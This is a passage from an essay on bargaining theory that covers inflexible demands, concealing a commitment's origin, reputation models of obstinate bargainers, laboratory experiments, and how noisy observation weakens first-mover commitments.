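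Envoys raise a different difficulty because they are only carrying out a policy that someone else chose. A commenter on Samin's post gave the example of customer-service staff who keep their jobs by sending complaining customers away with nothing and never passing complaints to their superiors. Their position is like that of the agent whom Schelling's board of directors sends to buy a house, and a customer who refuses to go away is resisting their employer. Samin replied that a capable agent could insist on the same restricted terms itself.

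Employers also limit their staff for innocent reasons. Suppose a shop forbids its clerks to refund more than $50 because some of them used to steal. It would keep that limit even if it expected every customer to hold out for more, so holding out cannot change it, and the customer should take the $50 or ask for the manager. But suppose the fear of theft would have justified a limit of $100, and the shop chose $50 because most customers settle for that. The demand is then only partly a bargaining tactic, and the customer has a reason to accept the $100 limit but resist the lower one.

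The case is even harder when the person holding the demand never chose it. Imagine parents who raise a daughter to walk away from anything under $9 out of $10, because they expect people to give in to her. She sincerely believes she deserves it and could no more settle for $5 than the robot could, but her parents still created the demand deliberately. If responders excused her because the idea wasn't hers, other parents would have a reason to raise their children the same way. The refusal policy therefore depends on whether her parents would have raised her differently if they had expected refusals, not on whether she is to blame. Refusing her may still seem unjust, since she loses the deal for something her parents did.

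If her parents had taught her to be proud for reasons unrelated to bargaining, her demand would be natural, and a responder would do best to concede. The two daughters might be impossible to tell apart by their behaviour.

Evolution is a hard case for the definition above. Suppose some people inherit a temperament that makes them insist on $9, while everyone else splits evenly. If responders concede to the stubborn more than five times in nine, the stubborn earn more than the flexible, and their temperament spreads over the generations. The demand counts as natural by the definition, because nobody created the temperament expecting others to concede. Yet conceding produces more such demands, so by Samin's test for boulders the responder has a reason to resist. The reason is weak for one person in a large population, whose refusals hardly affect which temperaments spread. It is stronger if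 most responders reason alike, because then they will refuse or concede together.

Samin's test seems the better guide here, because the original argument for refusing was that concessions bring more demands. A deliberate plan is the most common way for that to happen, but not the only one.

### How people treat intended and unintended offers

People take account of how an offer came about. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) had people play four small ultimatum games. In each, the proposer chose between two divisions of ten points. One was always eight points for the proposer and two for the responder, and the other changed from game to game.

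In *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008), responders rejected an 8–2 split 44% of the time when the proposer could instead have offered five points each, but only 9% of the time when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten. Accepting gave the responder two points in both games. A responder who wanted the most points would have accepted in both, and one who cared only about the final division would have made the same choice each time.

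The difference fits the argument for discriminating quite well. The 44% rejection rate was high enough to make the 8–2 split unprofitable, since a proposer who picked it averaged about 4.5 points, less than an even split would bring if responders nearly always accept it. Where the alternative was 10–0, the proposer averaged about 7.3 points from the 8–2 split, but responders had no reason to discourage it there because the alternative would have given them nothing.

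In a similar finding, people accept $2 far more readily when they know the experimenter has forbidden higher offers. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people act somewhat like algorithms that account for others' reasoning about them. Falk and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that people judge an offer partly by what else the proposer could have done. Someone simply angry at a mean choice would produce the same results as someone following a policy of deterrence.

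A stricter test takes the choice away from the proposer. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers drawn at random by a computer and offers chosen by a third party with no stake in the result. Fehr and Schmidt (2000), in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, report that the smallest offer people would accept was substantially lower when a computer drew it, but not significantly lower when the third party chose it. The third-party result is puzzling if people refuse low offers to discourage greed, since the third party could not have profited from a low offer.

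Weaknesses in the experiment make the puzzle hard to interpret. In two of its three conditions, people had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning their role. In one condition, the experimenters made offers that participants believed came from other people, and paid everyone a flat fee whatever they decided.

Falk and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their 2008 paper, using a different game and 112 students in Zurich. Both players started with 12 points. Player A could take up to six points from player B or give B up to six, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then reward A or spend up to six points on punishment. Each point B spent on punishment took three from A. B had to say in advance how they would respond to every move A might make.

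In one version A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B. The researchers matched the odds of each move to how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, because people can also resent a random device that seems loaded against them. This precaution is relevant to bargaining too, since someone has to choose the device.

| | A chose the move | Dice determined the move |
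|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in A's points after taking six | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| Median reduction in A's points after taking six | 9 | 0 |
| Share of B players who punished at least one taking move | 55% | 22% |
| Share of B players who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

Deliberately taking points left A worse off because B punished it. When A chose to take six points, A had 18 before B responded and an average of 9.91 afterwards, compared with 11.12 when A neither gave nor took. When a dice roll determined that A would take six points, A kept an average of 16.57.

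But over a fifth of the B players paid to punish A for the result of the dice, even though A had made no decision. The average punishments were small, and the typical player did nothing. *When Fairness Matters* (Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak, 2023) also found that people were more likely to reject unequal offers in an ultimatum game even when a lottery had assigned the offers. That study looked at how Black and White Americans respond to fair and unfair treatment, and it involved no deception. So not everyone follows the policy in the last row of the first table. Some people accept a loss to resist an outcome because it is unequal, which in the field example would mean leaving the grain to rot.

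The response also depends on what the other side knew. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which Kagel, Kim and Moser had people divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. An equal division of the money would have given the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal divisions much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value than if the proposer could not have known about it.

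None of these experiments let players bind themselves. In the 2003 games, the experimenters chose the proposer's options, so a proposer who could not offer an even split was not responsible for that. A direct test would let proposers choose which game to play while the responder watched. Some would give up the option of 5–5, leaving themselves only 8–2 and 10–0. If responders then rejected 8–2 about 44% of the time, they would be holding the proposer responsible for having no fair offer to make. If they rejected it about 9% of the time, they would be treating a limit the proposer chose like one the experimenters imposed, and giving up the fair option would be profitable.

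People might be lenient toward a bargainer that has signed away its right to settle, because it can truthfully say "there is no alternative." Falk and colleagues argue that politicians and business leaders like to say this because people object less to a harmful decision when law or international competition seems to have forced it.

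## Whether hiding the origin restores the advantage

If a responder concedes to demands that arose naturally but resists those that were deliberately created, bargainers who bind themselves have a reason to hide it. Union officials could quietly rouse their members over several months and then tell management that the members had always been this angry. If management can't tell whether this is true, it has to give the same answer to both kinds of demand.

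### Suspecting every inflexible demand

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claims that simple agents with ultimatums have no real power, because each is either as helpless as an ordinary rock or the creation of somebody cleverer, who is the true opponent. In the comments, one reader agreed about the true opponent and considered creators who hide their role perfectly. The reader argued that this disguise stops working once enough bargainers use it.

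Suppose responders have found that inflexible demands of unknown origin are usually natural, and so concede to them. Bargainers can then profit by creating such demands and hiding their origin. As more of them do this, a demand of unknown origin becomes increasingly likely to have been deliberately created. Responders start to resist all such demands, and hiding the origin no longer protects anyone. The commenter called predictions like the responders' "anti-inductive" because they become less accurate as people exploit them.

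The commenter didn't say how common disguised demands must become before a responder should change its answer. Suspecting that a demand is disguised matters only to a responder whose policy affects how many such demands people make, since a responder that simply gives its best response to each demand concedes wherever the demand came from.

### How many made demands it takes

In a simple model, meant only as an illustration, a responder meets N demands over a year for $9 out of $10 that appear whatever it does. It also meets M bargainers who will bind themselves to demanding $9 only if that earns them more than an even split. The responder cannot tell the two kinds of demand apart. It fixes its policy in advance, and the M bargainers predict it correctly.

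If the responder always concedes, all M bargainers bind themselves, and the responder collects $1 from each of the N + M demands. If it concedes just under 5/9 of the time, binding is worth slightly less than $5, so the M bargainers split the money evenly instead. The responder then earns about 5N/9 from the natural demands and 5M from the even splits. No other probability beats the better of these two. Conceding less than 5/9 of the time loses deals without deterring anyone else, and conceding more than that deters nobody, so the responder would earn more by conceding every time.

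Refusing is the better policy when 5N/9 + 5M is greater than N + M, that is, when M exceeds N/9. At that threshold, one in ten inflexible demands would be made rather than natural if the responder always conceded. Hiding the origin therefore gives an advantage only while that proportion would be below one in ten. If the responder knew each demand's origin, it would earn N + 5M by conceding to the natural ones and applying the rule to the others.

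The table gives the responder's yearly earnings when there are 90 natural demands.

| Bargainers who would bind themselves | Share of made demands if the responder always concedes | Always concede | Concede just under 5/9 of the time | Origins visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $95 | $75 | $115 |
| 10 | 10% | $100 | $100 | $140 |
| 20 | 18% | $110 | $150 | $190 |
| 45 | 33% | $135 | $275 | $315 |

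With five potential self-binders, the responder should accept inflexible demands, and each self-binder gains $4 from hiding the origin of its demand. With 20, the responder should resist every inflexible demand, and the self-binders gain nothing. The responder still loses $40 a year because it can't see which demands are natural and turns down four in nine of those.

The holders of natural demands lose much more. They average just under $5 each, compared with the $9 they would get if the responder could recognise them. A union whose members had been furious all along would therefore want to prove it to management, for example by showing the minutes of its old meetings.

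Even imperfect evidence about a demand's origin helps the responder. With 20 potential self-binders, suppose an inspection clears 80% of natural demands and mistakenly clears 10% of made ones. If the responder concedes to every cleared demand, a self-binder has a 10% chance of being cleared and getting $9. The responder makes up for this by conceding to uncleared demands slightly less often, just under 51% of the time, which keeps the earnings from binding below $5. The responder earns about $181, compared with $150 when it knew nothing about origins and $190 when it knew every demand's origin. A self-binder would have to disguise its demand very well to gain much, though evidence it supplied itself deserves little weight.

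The responder cannot find M by counting the demands it meets, because if refusal works, the M bargainers never bind themselves and every inflexible demand is natural. If the responder concluded from this that its suspicions were groundless and started to concede, the disguised demands would return. It needs to know how many made demands it would face if it conceded, and the best evidence is the experience of responders who do concede.

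### Smaller demands are easier to hide

The one-in-ten figure applies only to a demand for $9. For a demand of *D* dollars, where *D* is above 5, the same algebra gives a threshold of (10 − *D*)/10, the fraction of the money that the demand leaves the responder. A disguised demand for $8 is profitable as long as fewer than two in ten inflexible demands of that size would be made ones. For $6 the limit is four in ten, because refusing a natural demand for $6 wastes $4 and deterring a made one saves only $1. A self-binder who wants to stay hidden should make a smaller demand, though this also reduces its gain.

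Concealment is more useful in Chicken, where each refusal to swerve risks a crash. With the payoffs used earlier, Samin's rule does better than always swerving only if about half of the inflexible drivers would have been made that way on purpose.

Hiding a demand's origin also works only if there are natural demands of a similar size. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the economic literature, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe an experiment by Roth and Malouf in which pairs bargained over their chances of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, those who agreed always split the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, the agreements clustered around two divisions, one giving each person an equal chance and the other giving the person with the smaller prize a 75% chance, which made their expected winnings equal. People may be sincerely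 stubborn mostly about numbers they can defend as fair. If so, there are few natural demands for $9 when the two sides are alike, and someone who insists on $9 stands out.

### Self-binders who never considered the responder

In the model, the M bargainers must predict the responder's policy. A self-binder that ignores how responders behave, or wrongly expects them all to concede, will bind itself whatever the policy is. If it expected concessions, its demand counts as made, but refusing that demand costs the responder 45 cents on average and deters nobody. The arithmetic should therefore group such a self-binder's demand with the N natural demands.

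Suppose that 12 of the 20 self-binders in the earlier example never considered the responder's policy. Then 102 demands will appear whatever the policy is, and only eight depend on it. Conceding every time earns $110, while conceding just under 5/9 of the time earns about $97. The responder should therefore concede every time, even though 18% of the demands it meets come from self-binders.

This helps to assess the exception that worried the post's author, which was to yield to rivals that bound themselves before they could have known of it. The exception would be right if the responder could recognise everyone whose demand did not depend on its policy. The responder would then earn $102 from those demands and $40 from the other eight bargainers, or $142 in all.

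The exception is hard to apply safely because it can change who qualifies for it. Suppose that four of the 12 had heard that responders concede to people who never thought about them, and so deliberately avoided thinking about them. Their ignorance was a response to the policy, so they belong with the M bargainers. Then 98 demands appear whatever the responder's policy, and 12 depend on it. Conceding every time still earns $110, but conceding just under 5/9 of the time now earns about $114, so the responder should go back to resisting everyone it can't tell apart. To apply the exception safely, it would have to verify both what a self-binder knew and why it knew so little.

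Ignorance also comes in degrees. The post's author later suggested that an agent too simple to predict a sophisticated responder might still be influenced by it, because the responder's decision may be built from simpler ideas that the agent could reason about. For example, union officials who know nothing about a particular company may still believe that managements usually give in to an angry workforce. If this management decides as most others do, its refusal is part of a pattern the officials could have taken into account.

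The exception therefore gives an advantage only to bargainers who fall under it by accident, not to those who bind themselves because they have learned of it.

### Imitating obstinate people

Economists have studied a similar disguise without assuming that anyone can fix a policy in advance. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, consider two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom has some chance of being obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and rejects anything less. A flexible bargainer can make the same demand and hope to pass for an obstinate one, but, unlike a self-binder, can still give in.

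Players *i* and *j* demand shares *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, which add up to more than 1. Each player values a deal less the longer it takes, at discount rates *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ. The game is a war of attrition, in which each player holds out hoping the other will concede first.

Player *i* can concede at any moment and receive 1 − *a*ⱼ. Waiting a little longer costs *i* the interest on that sum, which is *r*ᵢ(1 − *a*ⱼ) per unit of time. Player *i* gains from waiting if *j* concedes in the meantime, because *i* then gets *a*ᵢ instead of 1 − *a*ⱼ, an improvement of *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1. If *j* concedes at rate λⱼ, waiting is exactly worth its cost when

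*r*ᵢ(1 − *a*ⱼ) = λⱼ(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

Solving for λⱼ, and then swapping the two players, gives the rate at which *i* concedes:

λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ)/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

Concessions have to be gradual and random for this to be an equilibrium. If *j* were certain to give in at noon unless it was obstinate, *i* would never give in just before noon. But then *j* would gain nothing by holding out through the morning, and would do better to concede at once. Each player therefore concedes at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

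Suppose A and B each demand $7 out of $10, and a deal loses value at a rate of 10% a day. A side that concedes gets $3, so waiting a day costs it about 30 cents. If the other side concedes at a rate of 7.5% a day, waiting also brings a 7.5% chance of an extra $4, which is worth 30 cents.

Because only flexible players concede, a player who has not conceded looks increasingly likely to be obstinate. If nobody concedes at the outset, an initial chance *z* of obstinacy grows to *z* × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. If A's apparent chance of being obstinate starts at 5%, it reaches about 22% after 20 days and 100% after 40. By then every flexible player has conceded, so if neither player has, both are obstinate and will never agree.

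The table repeats the calculation for other demands, with both sides asking for the same amount and a 5% chance that each is obstinate.

| Each side demands | Rate of concession per day | Days until only obstinate players remain | A flexible player expects | Average loss from the $10 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 15 | $4 | $2 |
| $7 | 7.5% | 40 | $3 | $4 |
| $8 | 3.3% | 90 | $2 | $6 |
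| $9 | 1.25% | 240 | $1 | $8 |

Nearly all of this loss comes from delay. The two sides fail to agree only if both are obstinate, which happens one time in 400. A flexible player expects the same payoff as it would get from conceding immediately, because that is one of its best choices. When the two sides are equally placed, neither gains by trying to look obstinate, because the other is doing the same.

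### Why nobody suggests an even split

Two flexible players who have each asked for $9 would both gain by settling on $5 each, but whichever player proposes this reveals that it is flexible, because an obstinate player never would. Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on Abreu and Gul's model, that revealing one's rationality "basically means admitting defeat".

This follows from an earlier result of Myerson's about bargaining in which only one side might be obstinate. Suppose everyone knows that B is flexible, but A might be obstinate. B will put off accepting A's demand only if it expects A to back down soon. Each time A holds firm, B becomes more convinced that A will never back down, so B eventually gives in. If the two can exchange offers very quickly, B gives in almost immediately, and A gets nearly everything it asked for, even if the initial chance that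 A was obstinate was tiny. So when B proposes an even split, a flexible A has no reason to accept, since it can get $9 by holding out a moment longer.

Real negotiators often lower their demands a little without then surrendering, which Fanning and Wolitzky count against this part of the model. They also describe work on mediation in which each side privately tells a mediator whether it would accept a compromise, and the mediator announces the compromise only if both say yes. This can reduce delay, but only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have said yes. Otherwise, a flexible player could say no, and its rival would conclude from the silence that the player was obstinate and give in to its full demand.

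### What a reputation for obstinacy buys

A bargainer gains from imitation when it starts with a stronger reputation than its rival. Suppose A and B each demand $7, but A has a 10% chance of being obstinate and B only 5%. If neither conceded at the outset, B would become certain that A was obstinate after about 31 days, while A would need about 40 days to become certain about B. That can't be an equilibrium, because a flexible B would surrender as soon as it was sure about A, and A would wait for that moment instead of conceding at the usual rate.

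Abreu and Gul show that both sides' reputations for obstinacy must reach certainty at the same time. B must therefore concede at the start with enough probability that, if it holds out, it looks as likely to be obstinate as A. Here B concedes at the start with probability one half. A flexible A then expects 0.5 × $7 + 0.5 × $3 = $5, while a flexible B expects $3. A gains an extra $2 from its reputation, but this only brings it up to an even split.

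Asking for less also helps. Suppose again that each side has a 5% chance of being obstinate, but A demands $6 while B still demands $7. A now concedes at a rate of about 13% a day and B at 10%, so A's reputation for obstinacy grows faster. B therefore has to concede at the start with a probability of about 53%, and a flexible A expects $4.58 instead of the $3 it would expect if it demanded $7. A player who demands more leaves the rival with less to lose by waiting, and so can concede less often and still keep the rival waiting. That player's reputation then grows more slowly, because it grows only as flexible players drop out.

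If obstinate people are very rare on both sides and make many different demands, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears and player *i* receives a share of *r*ⱼ/(*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ). Equally patient players get half each, and otherwise the more patient one gets more. The disguise itself then gives neither side an advantage. The result requires both kinds of obstinacy to become rare at the same rate. If one side is vastly more likely to be obstinate than the other, it gets nearly all of the largest demand it can plausibly make.

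Kambe studied a variation in which the origin of the demand can't be a clue, because both players start out flexible and choose their demands freely. Each then becomes stuck with its demand with some known probability, and neither can tell whether the other is stuck. In the equilibrium that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, the players ask for amounts that add up to exactly the whole, and they agree immediately. If A has a 10% chance of getting stuck and B a 5% chance, and they are equally patient, A asks for about $5.65, which is 65 cents more than an even split, and B asks for $4.35.

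These results depend on each player correctly anticipating the other's strategy. Wolitzky asked what share a bargainer could guarantee itself against a flexible rival who might hold any reasonable beliefs about the bargainer's behaviour. If the bargainer announces its demands and then becomes committed to them with probability *z*, the guaranteed share is 1/(1 − ln *z*). With a 5% chance of commitment, that is about a quarter of the money. To secure it, the bargainer must first ask for only that quarter, then raise its demand steadily to make up for any delay. The guaranteed share is much less than the advantage Schelling expected from a visible commitment.

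### A laboratory test

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by creating obstinate bargainers in a laboratory. Each participant made one opening demand. If the two demands were incompatible, both stayed fixed, and the pair entered a stage in which either side could give in at any time. In some sessions, participants did not know whether their opponent was another participant or a computer that never moved from a set demand. In the control sessions, they always faced another person.

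Participants made the computers' demands more often when computers might be present. They had realized that a flexible person could profit from being mistaken for a machine, as the theory describes. Some instead behaved like complementary types, who open by demanding only what an obstinate opponent would leave them.

But many participants went on asking for an equal split, and the disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people imitate obstinacy than to the predicted rates of concession. It does not test the argument from the forum exchange, because the experimenters fixed the number of computers and nobody could irrevocably bind themselves or announce a policy of refusing.

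### Why the two models disagree

In the N and M model, hiding among natural demands for $9 stops being profitable once one in ten inflexible demands would be a made one. In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible players go on imitating obstinate ones even when genuine obstinacy is extremely rare. The results differ because Abreu and Gul's flexible player concedes as soon as it is sure that its rival will not move, since $1 is better than nothing. It cannot decide beforehand to turn down four in nine such demands, so it cannot discourage imitators.

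A player that could visibly fix such a policy would no longer count as flexible in their model, since someone who always insists on $5 is already one of their obstinate types. But players in the model are either obstinate from the start or pretending to be, and none can choose to become obstinate. The responder in the N and M model can make that choice, and does so before the potential self-binders make theirs.

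If B suspects that A is only imitating an inflexible bargainer, it has a reason to hold out, because an imitator may give in later. But a bargainer that has bound itself and hidden that it did so can't give in, so B gains nothing by waiting. Refusing such a bargainer is worthwhile only if it deters others who have yet to bind themselves. An insurer that settles thousands of claims, and whose refusal rate every lawyer in town knows, may be able to deter them. Someone buying one house from a stranger probably can't, and is closer to Abreu and Gul's flexible player.

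A responder doesn't need to fix a policy if it has a better alternative to conceding. Compte and Jehiel added outside options to Abreu and Gul's model, which let either side walk away with a modest sum. If that sum is larger than what an obstinate rival offers, a flexible player who becomes convinced that its rival is obstinate leaves instead of conceding. Nobody then gains by looking obstinate, and two flexible players settle immediately. Fanning and Wolitzky add that this matters most when the obstinate demands are few and aggressive. A player who imitates an obstinate type with a moderate demand may still leave the other side more than it would get by walking away.

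Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this with participants who took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, participants might face robots that insisted on 70%. In some sessions, either side could walk away, which would give each a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30% a robot would leave them. Two flexible players should then have agreed at once, with the first proposer getting about 53%.

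When robots were present, the option to leave sharply reduced both imitation and delay. Without robots, it reduced delay but had no effect on imitation, even though many participants were stubborn of their own accord. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that the option discourages imitation only when people share a belief about how an obstinate bargainer behaves. In another treatment, they told participants after each game whether their opponent had been a robot or a human, so imitators knew their opponents would find out. This barely changed how often people imitated the robots.

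Participants also walked away more often than the theory predicts, and some rejected unequal offers worth more than the third they received for leaving. These extra refusals cancelled out the gains from faster agreement, so the groups with the option did no better overall than those without it. Aggressive demands remained common in the later games despite the refusals.

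## What happens when the commitment cannot be seen

Someone who hides where a demand came from still wants the rival to know that the demand is inflexible, as Schelling required of any commitment. A responder might therefore be able to protect itself by making sure it doesn't learn that the demand is inflexible, without refusing anything.

### The blindfold

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about commitment races used the game of Chicken to argue that a driver can remove a rival's reason to commit by refusing to watch. If A might throw out the steering wheel, B can put on a blindfold, and B will then do the same thing whether or not A still has a wheel. If B is going to swerve, A gets 5 just by driving on, so removing the wheel adds nothing. If B is going to drive on, A loses only 1 by swerving, but loses 100 if it has no wheel to turn. So once A knows about the blindfold, removing the wheel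 can only hurt A.

A can still drive on, though. If both drivers wear blindfolds, each has to guess what the other will do, and they are back in the original game. The commenter suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. B would then know what A's car was doing, but not whether A was still able to steer it.

Kokotajlo asked why the scanner would be an improvement. A driver with a scanner can react to the other car, so a driver with only a blindfold can drive on and expect the scanner's owner to get out of the way. But if each driver expects the other to bring a scanner, both may bring only a blindfold and crash. Refusing to look is also a commitment, because the driver must then act on what they already believed. On this view, the drivers are still racing to commit, now by blinding themselves.

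The commenter replied that leaving the scanner at home helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it. A hidden blindfold, like a hidden contract, doesn't change what the other driver does, and it also leaves the wearer with less information.

### Prediction instead of sight

The commenter also concluded that an agent that can rewrite itself has no strategic reason to become updateless, or to adopt any other binding policy, unless it expects others to notice the change.

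Kokotajlo thought this difficulty mostly disappears when agents learn about each other by reasoning or simulation. If A can simulate B, A discovers B's commitments without being shown them. Even if B declines to simulate A, A can still simulate B. Kokotajlo compared declining to putting on the blindfold. B commits itself to acting on its initial beliefs and hopes that A will see this and adapt.

The commenter thought that declining to simulate could do more. If two agents can deal with each other only through their models of each other, either can prevent any deal by declining to simulate the other, so they deal only when both expect to gain. This protects B from bargains that would leave it worse off than no contact, but not from a bad share, because $1 out of $10 is still a gain.

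Predictions can also be wrong or incomplete. Another reader of the post imagined a rival that simulates only the first 100 steps of an agent's reasoning, and so misses that the agent would recognise its commitment as a mistake at step 101. A third reader pointed out that an AI's code might not reveal everything that matters, just as a driver who throws out the steering wheel could have a friend waiting to fit another. Relying on prediction is therefore something like relying on an unreliable report of what the other side has done.

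### A slightly unreliable report

Most economic models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions and found that the first mover loses the advantage if there is even slight noise in how the move is observed.

His example has a leader and a follower, whom we can think of as two firms in the same market. The leader decides whether to expand, and the follower then decides whether to cut back. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, come from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016), a worked computer analysis of the example.

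| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader does not expand** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Expanding lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does. If the firms chose at the same time, the leader would not expand, the follower would hold steady, and each would get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, it cuts back after an expansion and holds steady otherwise. The leader then gets 5 by expanding and 4 by not expanding, so moving first raises its payoff by 1.

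Now suppose the follower sees only a report, which is right 99% of the time, and that neither firm randomises. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it treats any contrary report as an error and cuts back anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by not expanding, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader will not expand, it dismisses any report of an expansion and holds steady. The leader then gets 3 by expanding and 4 by not expanding, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one in pure strategies, and the outcome is the same as if the firms chose simultaneously. The same argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

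Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game, provided the follower always has a single best response.

Noise has a different effect in bargaining. Bagwell's leader would rather not have expanded once the follower has cut back. If A demands $9 and B asks for $1, A has no such regret, because $9 is the most it could get. That division is already an equilibrium of the demand game, so it remains one despite the noise, and so does an even split. A loses only the power to choose between them by binding itself first. If both sides expect an even split, B will dismiss a report that A has bound itself to $9 and ask for $5. A foresees this, so it has no reason to bind itself.

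A refusal policy has the same weakness, since it deters only proposers who believe the responder will follow it. If everyone is certain that responders accept any offer, a proposer who hears that a responder refuses some offers will assume the report is wrong.

It seems absurd to ignore a report that is right 99% of the time, and B does so only because it was completely certain beforehand. Suppose B thought there was a chance *z* that A would bind itself to $9, and that A would otherwise ask for $5. Asking for $1 is safe, while asking for $5 works only if A is not bound, so B should ask for $1 once it thinks A is more than 80% likely to be bound. After a report that A has bound itself, this is true when

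0.99*z*/(0.99*z* + 0.01(1 − *z*)) > 0.8,

which requires *z* to be above about 4%. If the report is right only 90% of the time, *z* must be above about 31%. A therefore benefits from a general belief that bargainers like A sometimes bind themselves, and it needs this belief more when the evidence of its own commitment is poor.

### An equilibrium close to full commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

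Let ε be the chance that the report is wrong. In this equilibrium, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. The follower always cuts back after a report of expansion. After a report of no expansion, it cuts back with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

If ε is 1%, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of no expansion is then equally likely to be true (a 1% chance of no expansion and a 99% chance of an accurate report) or false (a 99% chance of expansion and a 1% chance of an error). After such a report, the follower is indifferent between its two options and cuts back about 49% of the time. By expanding, the leader raises the overall chance that the follower cuts back from about 49.5% to 99.5%. The follower cutting back is worth 2 to the leader, so this increase is worth 1, which is exactly what the leader gives up by expanding. The leader averages about 4.99, almost as much as under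 perfect observation.

There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader expands only 1% of the time and averages about 4.01. So the noise leaves three equilibria, and the leader does well in only one. Turocy finds that this one exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. Even at 75%, the leader averages 4.5 and keeps half its advantage.

Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which picks the one close to full commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the analysis to more players. They found that, leaving aside games with special coincidences in their payoffs, a game where commitments are observed with slight noise always has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation.

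A small cost of looking can undermine a commitment as much as a small chance of error. B may have to pay a lawyer to read A's contract, and if B is already certain what it says, the fee is wasted. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when followers must pay a little to observe the leader's action, players in many standard games, including models of firms competing on quantity or price, get the same payoffs as if the action were invisible.

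This isn't true of every game. In the two-firm example, suppose looking costs the follower 0.01. The leader can expand 99% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. Neither can do better by changing, and the leader averages 5. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones.

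### What people do with noisy reports

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin in 1998, using payoffs with the same structure as Bagwell's example. In the noisy versions, the first mover wrote a choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters then wrote a report of the choice on the outside of the envelope. In one version the report was false if the chip was 100, and in another if it was 91 to 100. The second mover had to choose before opening the envelope.

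The table gives the number of first movers who chose the equivalent of expanding. They met a different opponent in each round.

| Chance of a false report | Rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction looks reasonable in the first round with 10% noise, but it fails as people gain experience. Second movers mostly treated the report as if it were the action itself. After a report of expansion, they failed to cut back in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%, which is no more often than when they could see the action directly (10.4%). First movers learned that the reports worked and began to commit. (With no noise, some seem to have become bored. Huck and Müller thought that several first movers gave up their advantage in the later rounds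 just for a change.)

The first movers' final choices are consistent with the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. There is less evidence on second movers, because few of them saw a report of no expansion. The results would also look much the same if second movers simply believed the reports they read.

Huck and Müller also chose payoffs that gave fairness little influence. No outcome paid the two players equally, and both pure equilibria were about equally unequal. The $10 game allows an even split, and people often refuse much smaller shares even when they know exactly what the other side has done. The experiment therefore shows that a little noise need not stop a commitment from working on people who would have given way to a visible one, but not how many people would give way to a demand for $9.

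### Agents with secret contracts

A bargainer can bind itself by sending an agent, as Schelling's board of directors did, and the rival may never see the agent's contract.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who hire agents under contracts that are common knowledge. It shows that any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between the agents.

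Suppose instead that A sends an agent to play the demand game under a secret contract that pays the agent only for bringing back $9. If B expects an ordinary bargainer and asks for $5, both sides get nothing, and A would have done better without the contract. If B expects such a contract and asks for $1, A could get the $9 by telling any agent to ask for it. The contract never changes what B does, so A has no strategic reason to write it.

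Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gives conditions under which unobservable contracts lose their value as commitments, but he says these conditions typically will not hold. He shows that contract terms employers write solely to make agents work harder or to share risk with them may commit the agents as a side effect.

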